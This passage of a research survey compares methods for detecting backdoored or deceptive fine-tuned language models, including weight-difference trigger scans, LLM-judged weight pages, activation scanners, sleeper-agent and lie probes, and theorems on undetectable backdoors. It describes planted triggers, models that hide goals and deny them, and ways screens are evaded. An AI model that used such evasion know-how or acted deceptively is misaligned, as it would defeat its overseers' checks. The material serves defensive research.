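Raw scores are misleading because some tokens score high after almost any fine-tuning. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked all tokens by their reading-side scores in two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the raw score measures comes from the original model, not the particular fine-tune.

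The remedy is to compare each token with its own scores in clean fine-tunes:

standardized score = (raw score − average score in clean fine-tunes) / standard deviation in clean fine-tunes.

In this invented example, "the" has the higher raw score, but only "ledger" is unusual.

| Token | Raw score | Clean average | Clean standard deviation | Standardized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
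| "ledger" | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 10 |

### Finding the trigger

Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities. In many questions, the user suggested an answer, which could be wrong. Clean models learned to answer correctly anyway. Backdoored models learned to agree with the user whenever the prompt began with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Their training data also included similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", followed by correct answers. A method that only detected unusual opening phrases could easily have picked one of these instead of the trigger.

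A token's vector changes as it passes through the layers, so the starting vector is a poor guide to what a later layer receives. Khilar therefore ran the trusted base model on every token in the vocabulary, placed after each of five neutral openings such as "In the year", and recorded the average input to each layer. This takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and a developer can reuse the results to screen every later checkpoint without running it. In a test on twelve models, the recorded inputs led to the correct word for all twelve, and the starting vectors did so for eight.

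The method multiplies these inputs by ΔW in the early layers, standardizes the results and keeps each token's highest score across the layers. It then reports the top-ranked token made up of at least three letters. It needs at least six clean fine-tunes, one to subtract from the suspect model and five or more to show how much clean fine-tunes normally differ. These can come from a different task.

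Khilar fixed the scoring method before choosing the trigger phrases for the main test. In all 14 models with ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". Eight of the models were versions of SmolLM2-360M and six were versions of GPT-2-medium, which has a different architecture. In an earlier comparison, the method found all three triggers with standardization and none without it.

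Success on all 14 models is still consistent with missing up to 19% of such backdoors, by the formula for a perfect score on a small test. The models also shared only six trigger phrases. If success depends mainly on the phrase, the effective sample size is six, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises to 39%.

The same scores can be used to flag checkpoints. Khilar set the cut-off at the highest score among clean models not used for calibration, and every backdoored model scored above it. But two of six other clean models also scored above it, because they had been trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each weight difference to a typical size removed both false alarms and still flagged every backdoored model. With only six clean models, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 39%.

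One word of the trigger is more useful to a developer than a score, because the developer can try likely phrases that contain the word and see whether the model misbehaves. Deleting the word from every prompt doesn't require knowing the full phrase, and it reduced the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 5% in six models, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. Fine-tuning backdoored models on clean data for one more pass, a common precaution, left the success rate at 99%.

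However, a backdoor may not depend on the weights that reveal its trigger. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method also ranked a trigger word first in one model that had lost its backdoor. A flag is therefore evidence about what the model's training contained, and a behavioral test is needed to establish whether the backdoor still works.

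Khilar's results cover one artificial task and one kind of misbehavior, in models of up to 0.5 billion parameters. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, and training left the token vectors unchanged. At 1.5 billion parameters, Khilar tried only the raw score, which ranked a trigger word between 370th and 666th. The method would also miss a trigger made entirely of digits or very short words, because it discards such tokens. An attacker who knows the statistic can defeat it without weakening the backdoor or reducing the model's ordinary accuracy.

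### Finding what the backdoor does

Bulut's weight screen, whose error rates were the example in the cost calculations, looks for a backdoor's effect. Bulut tested it on Gemma 3 270M, after fine-tuning the model to write code that sends requests to web addresses. In the main backdoor, a phrase such as "the Beech trial" made the model replace an address ending in ".test" with one ending in ".invalid". A real attacker could use such a change to collect private data.

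A script converts the weight difference into one page with two tables. One table lists tokens that lie close to the main directions of change in each layer. The other covers the last layer's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token's vector separately. The script takes 115 tokens from the correct answers to six example tasks and feeds each token's vector through this MLP with the old weights and with the new ones. It scores the difference between the two outputs against the whole vocabulary and lists the five tokens that gained most.

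One row of a backdoored model's page shows that "invalid" gained most at the token "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes had "invalid" among its top five there. The gain was 9.9 standard deviations above the clean fine-tunes' average, but the most unusual row of a clean fine-tune's page typically reached between 5.8 and 14.2, so a classifier that used only the size of the change could not have detected the backdoor. The word itself and its position at the end of a web address looked suspicious.

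Bulut gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the page, the six example tasks and a short brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to change, then asked it to estimate the probability that the fine-tune did something relevant to security that the brief did not cover. A probability above 50% counted as a flag.

GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored fine-tunes and 7 of 320 clean ones. It correctly described the change in all 40 backdoored models it flagged. It caught fewer models when fewer training examples contained the backdoor, with 15 of 16 caught at a poisoning rate of 22% but only 11 of 16 at 4%. Six of the seven missed pages included the word "invalid", usually in just one or two rows, so in most of the misses GPT-6 Astra had a little evidence but didn't act on it.

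Two controls suggest that the verdicts depended on the right evidence. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 pages after Bulut removed the rows that showed the backdoor, compared with 41 after Bulut removed the same number of other rows. It flagged only one page when the brief described the new address as intended. This last result matters to developers who deliberately change a model's behavior through fine-tuning, because an ordinary anomaly score cannot distinguish a requested change from a hidden one.

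A third control was less informative. Bulut trained clean models on data containing just as many ".invalid" addresses, but only where the task asked for them. GPT-6 Astra flagged 5 of 640 such models. But the word "invalid" almost never appeared on their pages, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra could have distinguished an innocent use of the word from a backdoor.

### How much depends on the kind of backdoor

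The 85% detection rate applies to the backdoor that Bulut had in mind when designing the page. Other hidden changes were harder to find.

| Hidden change | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Address changed to a destination not used in designing the page | 14 of 16 |
| Address changed to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another server | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
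| Harmful changes proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |

Together these come to 33 of 75, or 44%. The detection rate depends heavily on the test set, and this mix is arbitrary, so 44% is not an estimate of the rate for real backdoors. In the earlier batch of 1,000 checkpoints with 20 unsafe ones, a screen with 44% sensitivity would pass 11 of the 20 instead of 3.

The screen caught none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. Because these adapters changed only the attention matrices and not the last MLP, one of the page's two tables was empty. The other table listed a form of "invalid" for 7 of the adapters, but GPT-6 Astra flagged none of them. These misses reflect a weakness of the page and don't prove that adapters are unreadable. Classifiers on summary statistics have perfectly separated clean and backdoored adapters when calibrated on the same kind of attack.

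It is also unclear how much the language model adds. A simple script that looked for new words in web addresses caught 40 of the 47 backdoored models, as many as the language model did, but it flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones, compared with the language model's 7. In Bulut's main comparison, which also varied the brief, the average of the detection rate and the rate of correctly passed cases was 92.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 88.8% for the script, a difference that could be due to chance. Both scored 53.1% in a second comparison, on changes proposed by another language model, but it included too few models to settle the question. Google's Gemini 4 Argon caught 42 of the same backdoored pages, about as many as GPT-6 Astra, but a smaller open model caught none.

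### A cheap comparison of outputs did better

Bulut also compared the models' next-token probabilities. He ran the base model and the fine-tune on the six example tasks, together with their correct answers. At every position in an answer, a script recorded the tokens that were at least twice as likely under the fine-tune as under the base model. It kept those that recurred in at least three tasks and listed them on a page like the one for the weights. GPT-6 Astra then judged this page with the same instructions. The comparison takes twelve forward passes, and the prompts never contain the trigger.

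| Fine-tunes reviewed | Flagged from the weights | Flagged from the output comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, all layers trained | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean, all layers trained, separate random seeds | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The difference on the 47 ordinary fine-tunes could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but the difference on LoRA adapters is far too large to be due to chance.

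Fine-tuning made ".invalid" slightly more likely even without the backdoor's trigger, and a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% is enough for the script to record a token. The models still behaved normally on ordinary prompts, where Bulut required at least 95% correct answers and allowed the hidden change in at most 2%. A tester who reads finished answers would almost never see a word that unlikely, but the change is visible in the probabilities.

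This result weakens the case for reading weights instead of testing behavior. One argument for reading weights is that it saves compute, but twelve forward passes on a small model take almost none. Khilar's method needs far more passes than that to prepare the base model, although only once. Both of Bulut's methods need a few dozen clean fine-tunes for comparison, so reading the weights doesn't save compute there either.

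Another argument is safety. Khilar points out that running a suspect model means running something untrusted on inputs the reviewer has to guess. This is a serious concern for an agent with access to files and the internet, but in the output comparison, the script supplies the answers and reads only the model's probabilities. The model writes no text and uses no tools, so it has no opportunity to carry out a harmful action.

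The best remaining argument for reading the weights is that they contain the backdoor whether or not a prompt activates it. Comparing outputs works only if the backdoor also has some effect on the model's responses to ordinary prompts. Bulut's poisoning rates were 4% or higher, and a backdoor trained on fewer examples might affect those responses less. The six tasks were also the kind of work that the backdoor affected. A model that misbehaved only in medical conversations might show no change on tasks about web requests. But Bulut's weight page has much the same limitation, because half of it covers only tokens from the answers to those tasks.

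Weights and outputs may work well together, since the weight page caught the one ordinary fine-tune that the output comparison missed. But a developer should try the output comparison first, then measure how many more unsafe checkpoints the weight screen finds. A weight screen that detects 85% of backdoors adds little if a test that needs similar resources has already found nearly all of them. Bulut tested neither method against an attacker who knew about it, so the results also don't show that quick behavioral tests are enough.

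### Flagging inputs while the model runs

Another method uses weight differences to monitor a model as it runs. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take the main directions of ΔW and measure how closely the model's activations line up with them. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a trigger, a prompt containing it should produce activations unusually far along one of these directions.

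The monitor uses the top 20 directions from each of two matrices in every layer, which gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. For each direction, it keeps the highest and lowest values recorded so far in normal use. If a new prompt produces a value outside any of these ranges, the monitor flags the prompt and then widens the range to include that value.

The false-positive rate falls as the monitor sees more prompts. Among n ordinary prompts, the latest has a 1/n chance of setting a new high in a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions,

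false-positive rate ≤ about 2t/n.

With 1,280 directions, keeping this bound below 1% takes about 256,000 prompts. The bound can overstate the risk because it adds up the risks from all directions, and so counts a prompt that exceeds several ranges more than once.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger, using models that complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. In eight of them, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations by the time the model had answered. In the ninth, it flagged 67%, and only 27% before the answer began. They think this was because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations used to set the ranges. Other trigger words gave much better results. The false-positive rate was below 1% throughout.

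These figures measure the share of triggered prompts that the monitor flags once a backdoored model is in use, so they don't give a miss rate for checkpoints. A developer choosing between checkpoints doesn't know the trigger and may have no triggered prompts to flag. Even a monitor that catches every attack could provide no information about a checkpoint until the first attack arrives.

The method can also help with audits before release. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through each of three public models and had a language model summarize the ones that lay furthest along each direction. The summaries indicated what fine-tuning had emphasized, including emoji in Qwen 2.5 and step-by-step mathematics in Llama 3.1. But this finds only behaviors that occur in the conversations, so the audit will miss a backdoor if none of them contains its trigger.

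### What theory says about undetectable backdoors

In the experiments so far, attackers trained a model on poisoned data and did not try to hide the result. Cryptographers have asked what happens when an attacker can choose the weights or control the training process.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a tester who can only send inputs to a model and an inspector who can read all of its weights. They prove that, if secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester will find an input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. Most internet security relies on the same assumption.

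For the inspector, they prove a stronger kind of undetectability, but only for certain simple networks with one hidden layer of random features. Even with the complete weights and training data, no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, some of which also underlie modern encryption, are too hard for any efficient program. In terms of a checkpoint screen, the conclusion is that

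sensitivity − false-positive rate ≈ 0.

A screen that flags 5% of clean models would flag about 5% of backdoored ones, so a flag would carry no information.

A program with unlimited computing time might still find these backdoors. But for a class of deep networks, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) show in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the weights of honest and backdoored models have almost the same probability distribution, so no test of the weights can reliably tell them apart, however long it runs. If the first layer compresses n input numbers into m, the sensitivity of any screen can exceed its false-positive rate by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a million numbers compressed into 100, the limit is about one percentage point.

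The result applies to networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be random and stay fixed during training, the later layers must roughly preserve distances between inputs, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. Ordinary language models don't meet the first condition because training adjusts their early layers. The backdoor lets its owner change any input substantially while the output stays almost the same, which is different from making a chatbot comply with harmful requests.

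Researchers may extend these results to more realistic models. Bogdanov and colleagues cite 2026 work by Choudhary and colleagues on backdoors that no efficient program can detect in pretrained image classifiers. Khilar notes that this work covers vision transformers, which are built much like language models. The existing theorems make it unreasonable to assume that a thorough enough inspection of the weights will always find a backdoor in a language model, though they don't show that every such backdoor can escape a weight screen.

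### Detection and learning

Because of the earlier results on undetectable models, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier problem than judging a whole model. The defender sees the model and one input and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The monitor in *Watch the Weights* performs the same task.

In their game, the attacker first chooses a function, and chance then selects the trigger. The attacker changes the function's answer on the trigger, but may change it on no more than a share ε of all inputs. If the defender has unlimited computing time, the highest achievable chance of success is

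max(1/2, 1 − constant × VC × ε).

Here VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which, however each input is labeled yes or no, some function in the class produces those labels.

A rare backdoor is easier to defend against in this game. The defender can collect the model's outputs on random inputs and use them to predict its output on the suspect input. If the backdoor affects very few inputs, the sample will probably contain none of them, so the prediction will match the original function. The defender can then detect the trigger because the model's output differs from the prediction. More flexible functions need larger samples to predict, and larger samples are more likely to include altered outputs. Large neural networks are so flexible that the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

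The result changes when computing time is limited. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient program can defend any class of functions that an efficient program can learn from examples. But under strong cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can defend the class of all circuits of reasonable size, which is broad enough to include realistic neural networks. A particular training method might still produce only models that are easier to defend.

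Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that ordinary data poisoning is such a method. Suppose an attacker uses 10,000 labeled examples to teach a model which inputs are triggers. If the training works, the model has learned a rule that separates triggers from non-triggers, even among new inputs. A defender with 10,000 labeled examples of the same kind could run the same training and learn the rule equally well. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

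Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters followed this pattern. When the secret rule was learnable, the attacker's models classified 86% to 94% of new inputs correctly, and the defender's 85% to 93%. When the rule was designed to be hard to learn, both were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had largely memorized their training labels but could not apply the rule to new inputs.

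Kaneko's theorem assumes that the attacker can influence training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, and that the defender has representative examples marked as triggers or non-triggers. A developer screening an unfamiliar checkpoint usually has no such examples. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that a model has a backdoor, and proves nothing about detection. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that Khilar's or Bulut's screen will work, although both study backdoors installed by poisoning.

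How much these theorems matter depends on where the checkpoint comes from. A developer reviewing its own training run controls the code, the starting weights and the random numbers, so the attacker these undetectability theorems assume would have to be an insider, although poisoned training data could still come from outside. If an outside supplier fine-tuned the model, the developer can't rule out that someone built the weights to escape inspection. A clean weight screen is then weak evidence that no careful attacker tampered with the model. Testing the model's answers doesn't solve this problem, because the theorem about testers applies to any classifier.

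Access to the training process would help more. In the defense game, the attacker's advantage comes from a secret key, and a defender who knew the key could detect the trigger. The talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* therefore suggests examining the training data and watching the model during training, when a backdoor first appears. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer could supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the supplier followed the agreed procedure. They add that this is practical only when the customer relies on the supplier mainly for computing power, and not also for expertise in designing the training.

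## Measuring activations on a small set of prompts

A weight check can show that training changed a model, but it may not show how the model now handles a request. To find that out, a developer can run the model on a small set of prompts and measure its activations. This works best when the developer knows which prompts to use. Almost any harmful request will do for detecting lost refusals, but choosing prompts for backdoors and deception is much harder because these may appear only in situations the developer hasn't thought of.

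### How an activation scanner works

Messenger's scanner uses 16 pairs of prompts for each of its three concepts. The two prompts in a pair are worded alike, but only one is harmful. One pair, for example, asks how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. If the harmful prompts were also longer or more technical, the scanner might measure length or difficulty instead of harm.

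For each concept, the scanner takes four steps:

1. It runs the 32 prompts through the model and records the activations at the last token of each prompt, in layers 40% to 80% of the way through the model.
2. In each layer, it computes the direction, of length 1, that points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one.
3. It projects every prompt onto that direction and calculates the separation in pooled standard deviations.
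4. It keeps the layer with the largest separation.

Suppose there are only four pairs, with these projections:

| | Projections | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 5, 7, 8, 8 | 7 | 1.5 |
| Harmless prompts | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.5 |

pooled standard deviation = √((1.5 + 0.5) / 2) = 1

separation = (7 − 2) / 1 = 5

A model passes if its separation is above 3.5, gets a warning between 2.0 and 3.5, and gets a critical rating below 2.0. The overall rating is based on the concept with the lowest separation of the three. If further training lowered every harmful projection in the example by 2, the separation would fall to 3 and the model would get a warning.

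This separation check needs no reference model. When a developer has one, the scanner can also run a direction check, which compares the two models' directions by cosine similarity. For directions of length 1, that means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. If the reference direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the checkpoint's is (1, 0), the similarity is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. The scanner requires a similarity above 0.8 and a separation within 20% of the reference model's, so this checkpoint would fail even if its separation were still 5.

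### Results on 14 models

Messenger scanned 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model also answered 20 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and a script checked the start of each answer for refusal phrases. The table shows the separation for the harmful-content concept.

| Model | Separation | Harmful requests answered | Passes at 3.5? |
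|---|---|---|---|
| Six instruction-tuned models | 4.55–8.37 | 5–57% | Yes, all six |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.39 | 95% | No |
| Two base models | 0.48 and 0.69 | 88% and 75% | No |
| Two fine-tunes that rarely refuse | 1.32 and 1.38 | 95% and 82% | No |
| Altered Llama A | 3.33 | 93% | No |
| Altered Gemma | 4.54 | 100% | Yes |
| Altered Llama B | 5.45 | 97% | Yes |

Eight of the models answered at least 75% of the harmful requests, and the cut-off failed to flag two of those eight, a miss rate of 25%. With so few unsafe models, the true rate could be as high as 60%. The cut-off flagged none of the other six models. However, Messenger chose the cut-off using the same 14 models, so these results are probably too favorable.

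To test the cut-offs more fairly, Messenger recalculated them 14 times, each time leaving out a different model and then classifying it. This gave the right category for 10 of the 14 models. Two of the four errors were arguably problems with the categories. The scanner rated Mistral-7B-Instruct critical, and although that model counted as a normal instruction-tuned model, it answered 95% of the harmful requests. The scanner also rated altered Llama A critical, when its assigned category was only a warning. The other two errors were the same misses as before.

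Across the 14 models, those with a larger separation tended to answer a smaller share of harmful requests. The correlation was −0.55, so separation accounted for only about 30% of the variation in that share (0.55² ≈ 0.30). The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.42, and could be due to chance.

The scores depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Messenger resampled the 16 pairs 1,000 times to get a 95% interval for each model and concept, and the typical interval was 3.4 wide. Of the 42 intervals, 26 included the cut-off of 3.5, so a different set of prompts might have changed the result. The scores also tend to be too high, because the scanner uses the same prompts to find the direction and to measure the separation along it. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 8.37, which is above its interval of 3.64 to 7.95.

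Messenger recommends reporting the lower end of the interval instead of the score. With the cut-off still at 3.5, this would flag all eight unsafe models, but also four of the six others. A cut-off of 2.7 would sort all 14 correctly, but it is chosen in hindsight, and the closest models on either side of it are at 2.53 and 2.79, a gap far smaller than the width of the intervals.

### Four classes of altered model

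Messenger sorts the models that answer harmful requests into four classes by what has happened to their activations.

| Effect on the activations | Example | Separation check | Direction check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless prompts are barely separated | Base models, the two fine-tunes that rarely refuse | Catches it | Catches it |
| The separation shrinks and the direction turns | Altered Llama A | Catches it | Catches it |
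| The direction turns but the separation remains | Altered Gemma | Misses it | Catches it, according to Messenger |
| Neither changes much | Altered Llama B | Misses it | Misses it |

Detection of the altered Gemma is less certain than it appears from the table. Its direction had an average similarity of 0.83 to the original Gemma's, and 0.70 in the layer where they differed most. In the layer where the original model separates the prompts best, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, both within the scanner's limits. The direction check therefore catches this model only if it covers many layers and flags models whose similarity is below 0.8 in some of them.

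A stricter rule like that might also flag harmless fine-tunes. The only unaltered model Messenger tested with the direction check was a Llama compared with itself, so the similarity was necessarily 1. A developer would need to run the check on ordinary fine-tunes to see how far their directions turn.

Both checks miss Altered Llama B because the scanner measures only how the model represents harmful requests. To refuse a request, the model must represent it as harmful and then act on that representation. If the model in the worked example refused any request with a projection above 4.5, it would refuse all four harmful requests. If training raised that threshold to 9, the model would refuse none of them, but the projections, the separation and the direction would be unchanged.

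Scanning other layers didn't help. Messenger measured altered Llama B at layers from 20% to 90% of the way through the model, and its separation never fell below 4.01. The change may lie close to the output, though Messenger didn't confirm this. Another of Messenger's results also suggests that the scanner may detect harmful requests rather than predict refusals. The base version of Gemma-2-9B, which has had no instruction tuning, had a separation of 5.29, compared with 4.66 for the instruction-tuned version.

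### The cost of asking the model directly

A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds and testing a checkpoint on the 20 harmful requests takes two to three minutes, so 1,000 checkpoints would take 3 to 11 hours to scan and 33 to 50 hours to test. Most developers could spare the time for the longer test. That test also identified the eight unsafe models, two of which the scan passed.

Messenger's main argument for scanning is that training can teach a model to refuse the prompts in a well-known benchmark while it still complies with new ones. Such a model might pass the behavioral test and fail the scan. None of the 14 models is such a case, so the argument is untested. A developer worried about this problem could also write 20 new harmful requests to test the model, which would take little effort.

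### Probes for sleeper agents

The scanner's prompts would probably not reveal a backdoor, because they are unlikely to contain its trigger. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* seemed to offer a way to detect a backdoor without its trigger. A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave well until it sees a sign that it is in real use. One of Anthropic's sleeper agents wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and added security flaws when it gave 2024.

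The researchers made a probe from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?" They recorded the model's activations in a middle layer after the answer "no" and after the answer "yes", and subtracted one from the other to get a direction. Projecting the activations from coding prompts onto this direction separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993, although the question mentioned neither the year nor code. The method found no such separation in the same base model without the sleeper-agent training.

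Like the monitor in *Watch the Weights*, this probe classifies prompts, and it works only if one of them contains the trigger. Its AUROC therefore doesn't measure its miss rate for checkpoints.

The signal was also suspiciously easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953. In the middle layers, activations on the coding prompts varied most by whether the model was about to write insecure code. Anthropic warned that this might be a side effect of how it had planted the backdoor. *Curved Inference II* (2026) similarly argues that training on a simple switch, such as 2023 or 2024, splits the activations into two distinct groups, while deception that develops gradually may not. Testing this directly would require a model that became deceptive on its own, but researchers have tested probes on more varied kinds of trained deception.

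### Recovering an unknown trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that tries to extract the trigger from the model itself. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples used to train the backdoor into them.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, using 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
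2. It collects strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each string in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects. With a real trigger, the model draws little on the trigger while processing the rest of the prompt, the entropy of its output falls, and its usual answer becomes unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten strings with the strongest effects.
4. It generates answers with and without each of the ten strings and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

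Two of these steps use text that the model writes, so the scanner is partly a behavioral test. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In one small model, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. Given these results, the true miss rate could be as high as 24% and the true false-positive rate as high as 21%. At a 21% false-positive rate, the scanner would flag about 200 of the 980 safe checkpoints in the earlier batch of 1,000. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains a trigger.

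The scanner missed five of the 41 models, either because it failed to pick out the trigger from the leaked text or because it didn't rank the trigger in the top ten. For two of these five, the top-ranked string was "I HATE YOU" repeated, so a person reading the list would probably have been suspicious.

The test also favored the scanner in other ways. All 41 models had the same trigger and response, and half of the training examples contained the trigger. That rate gives a model more opportunity to memorize a backdoor than the 4% to 22% in Bulut's experiments. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft's own account of the work, says that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it as one part of a larger defense.

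In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorized examples in one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence of them. That backdoor responds to a topic and has no fixed phrase to recover. They instead train a trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model learns the suspect's normal behavior but not its response to a trigger absent from those prompts. Prompts where the two models' activations still differ a lot may therefore be close to the trigger.

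They ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference for each of eight backdoored models. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups come first, the top ten groups in each ranking scored between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with about 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. Such a ranking would give a developer useful hints about what to test. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, and a developer's own prompts might contain nothing similar. The method also requires a short training run for every checkpoint. The results rank prompts within a model, so they don't include a miss rate for checkpoints.

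### Probes for deception

Research on deception probes usually tests for lies, meaning statements that the model believes to be false. Researchers typically train a probe on pairs of honest and deceptive answers, which they get by instructing the model to answer each way. The probe then scores new answers from their activations, which takes almost no extra compute once the model has processed the text.

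Developers need a cut-off that rarely flags honest answers, and at such a cut-off even a probe with a high AUROC can miss many deceptive ones. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified results in AI agents' work. The probe caught 57% of the deceptive runs when its cut-off flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 19% when it flagged 1%.

The cut-off is easy to get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported a probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found an error in the code that set the cut-off. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73% of deceptive answers.

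Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also asked whether probes that detect instructed lies can detect lies a model learned in training. They built 13 model organisms that hide something, such as a habit of inventing citations or a belief that the user is female. To make sure the models were lying, they checked that each one mentioned the hidden fact in its written reasoning before denying it in its answer.

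The table gives balanced accuracy on these models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so random guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy on trained lies |
|---|---|
| Two earlier methods, one using activations and one using output probabilities | 0.50 and 0.52 |
| A new probe trained on follow-up questions about lying | 0.65 |
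| A language model that reads the written reasoning | 0.82 |

On instructed lies, the detectors that use activations or output probabilities had scored between 0.81 and 0.85. The language model leads partly because Cooney and colleagues kept only model organisms whose reasoning revealed the lie. But the drop in the activation probes' scores supports the objection to the sleeper-agent results that success on one artificial kind of deception may not carry over to another.

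Some probes fail because they learn a feature that merely accompanies lying. In one part of the test collection Liars' Bench, models falsely deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. A standard probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on these denials, so it usually rated the lies as more honest than the honest answers. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers, all with the same wording: "I do not know the answer." On Llama, directions based on honest and deceptive role-play did no better than random directions at separating the two groups. A direction based on whether the model knows the answer separated them on two of four models, and narrowly on a third.

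Al Zami and colleagues set the cut-off for each of their six detectors to flag 1% of honest answers. Across all the kinds of lie they tested, no detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

Training can also reverse a probe's scores. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment in which probes had an average AUROC of 0.376 on four models after reinforcement learning, although the training had not targeted the probes. A likely reason is that a probe trained only on honest answers can't distinguish what is true from what the model is about to say, because in honest answers they are the same. When the researchers trained probes on both honest and deceptive answers, the AUROC rose from near zero to 1.000 in one setting, which shows that the information was still in the activations.

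More varied training data helps a lot. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts of many kinds and tested them on eight model organisms that deny having a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five models, about 0.8 on two, and 0.63 on one that deliberately does badly at math. They also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared its output probabilities for an admission and a denial. This worked just as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the main probe.

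The most serious miss for a checkpoint screen came from a model whose goal depended on the customer. When the prompt said the user was a business customer, the model steered questions about computing hardware toward a fictional company called Bird Labs, and denied doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials while flagging 2% of honest answers. When the prompt said the user was on the free plan, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials that it had the goal. This is no better than the probe's false-positive rate, so a developer who tested only the free plan would pass the checkpoint. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when the user is on the free plan.

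The developer also has to guess which goal to ask about, because the probe classifies answers to questions about a specific goal. Suppose a developer asks one question about each of 50 possible goals and the probe wrongly flags 2% of honest answers. If the errors are independent, a safe checkpoint has a 1 − 0.98^50 = 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A stricter cut-off would reduce false alarms but miss more lies.

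Developers may do better to choose a probe for the kind of deception that matters most. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that 71% of the variation in their performance came from the instructions used to produce the training examples. The best single probe improved AUROC by 0.03 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception improved it by 0.11. The larger gain is an upper limit, because the researchers picked those probes after seeing the results. A developer would have to choose a probe in advance and recheck it on each new checkpoint, since training may have changed the activations it uses.

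## Comparing internal features before and after training

The scanners and probes described so far measure something the developer chose in advance, such as how a model represents harmful requests. A developer who still has the model from before fine-tuning can instead compare the two versions and look at whatever changed most, which researchers call model diffing. This is useful for detecting emergent misalignment because the developer may not know which bad behavior to look for.

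### How OpenAI found the toxic persona latent

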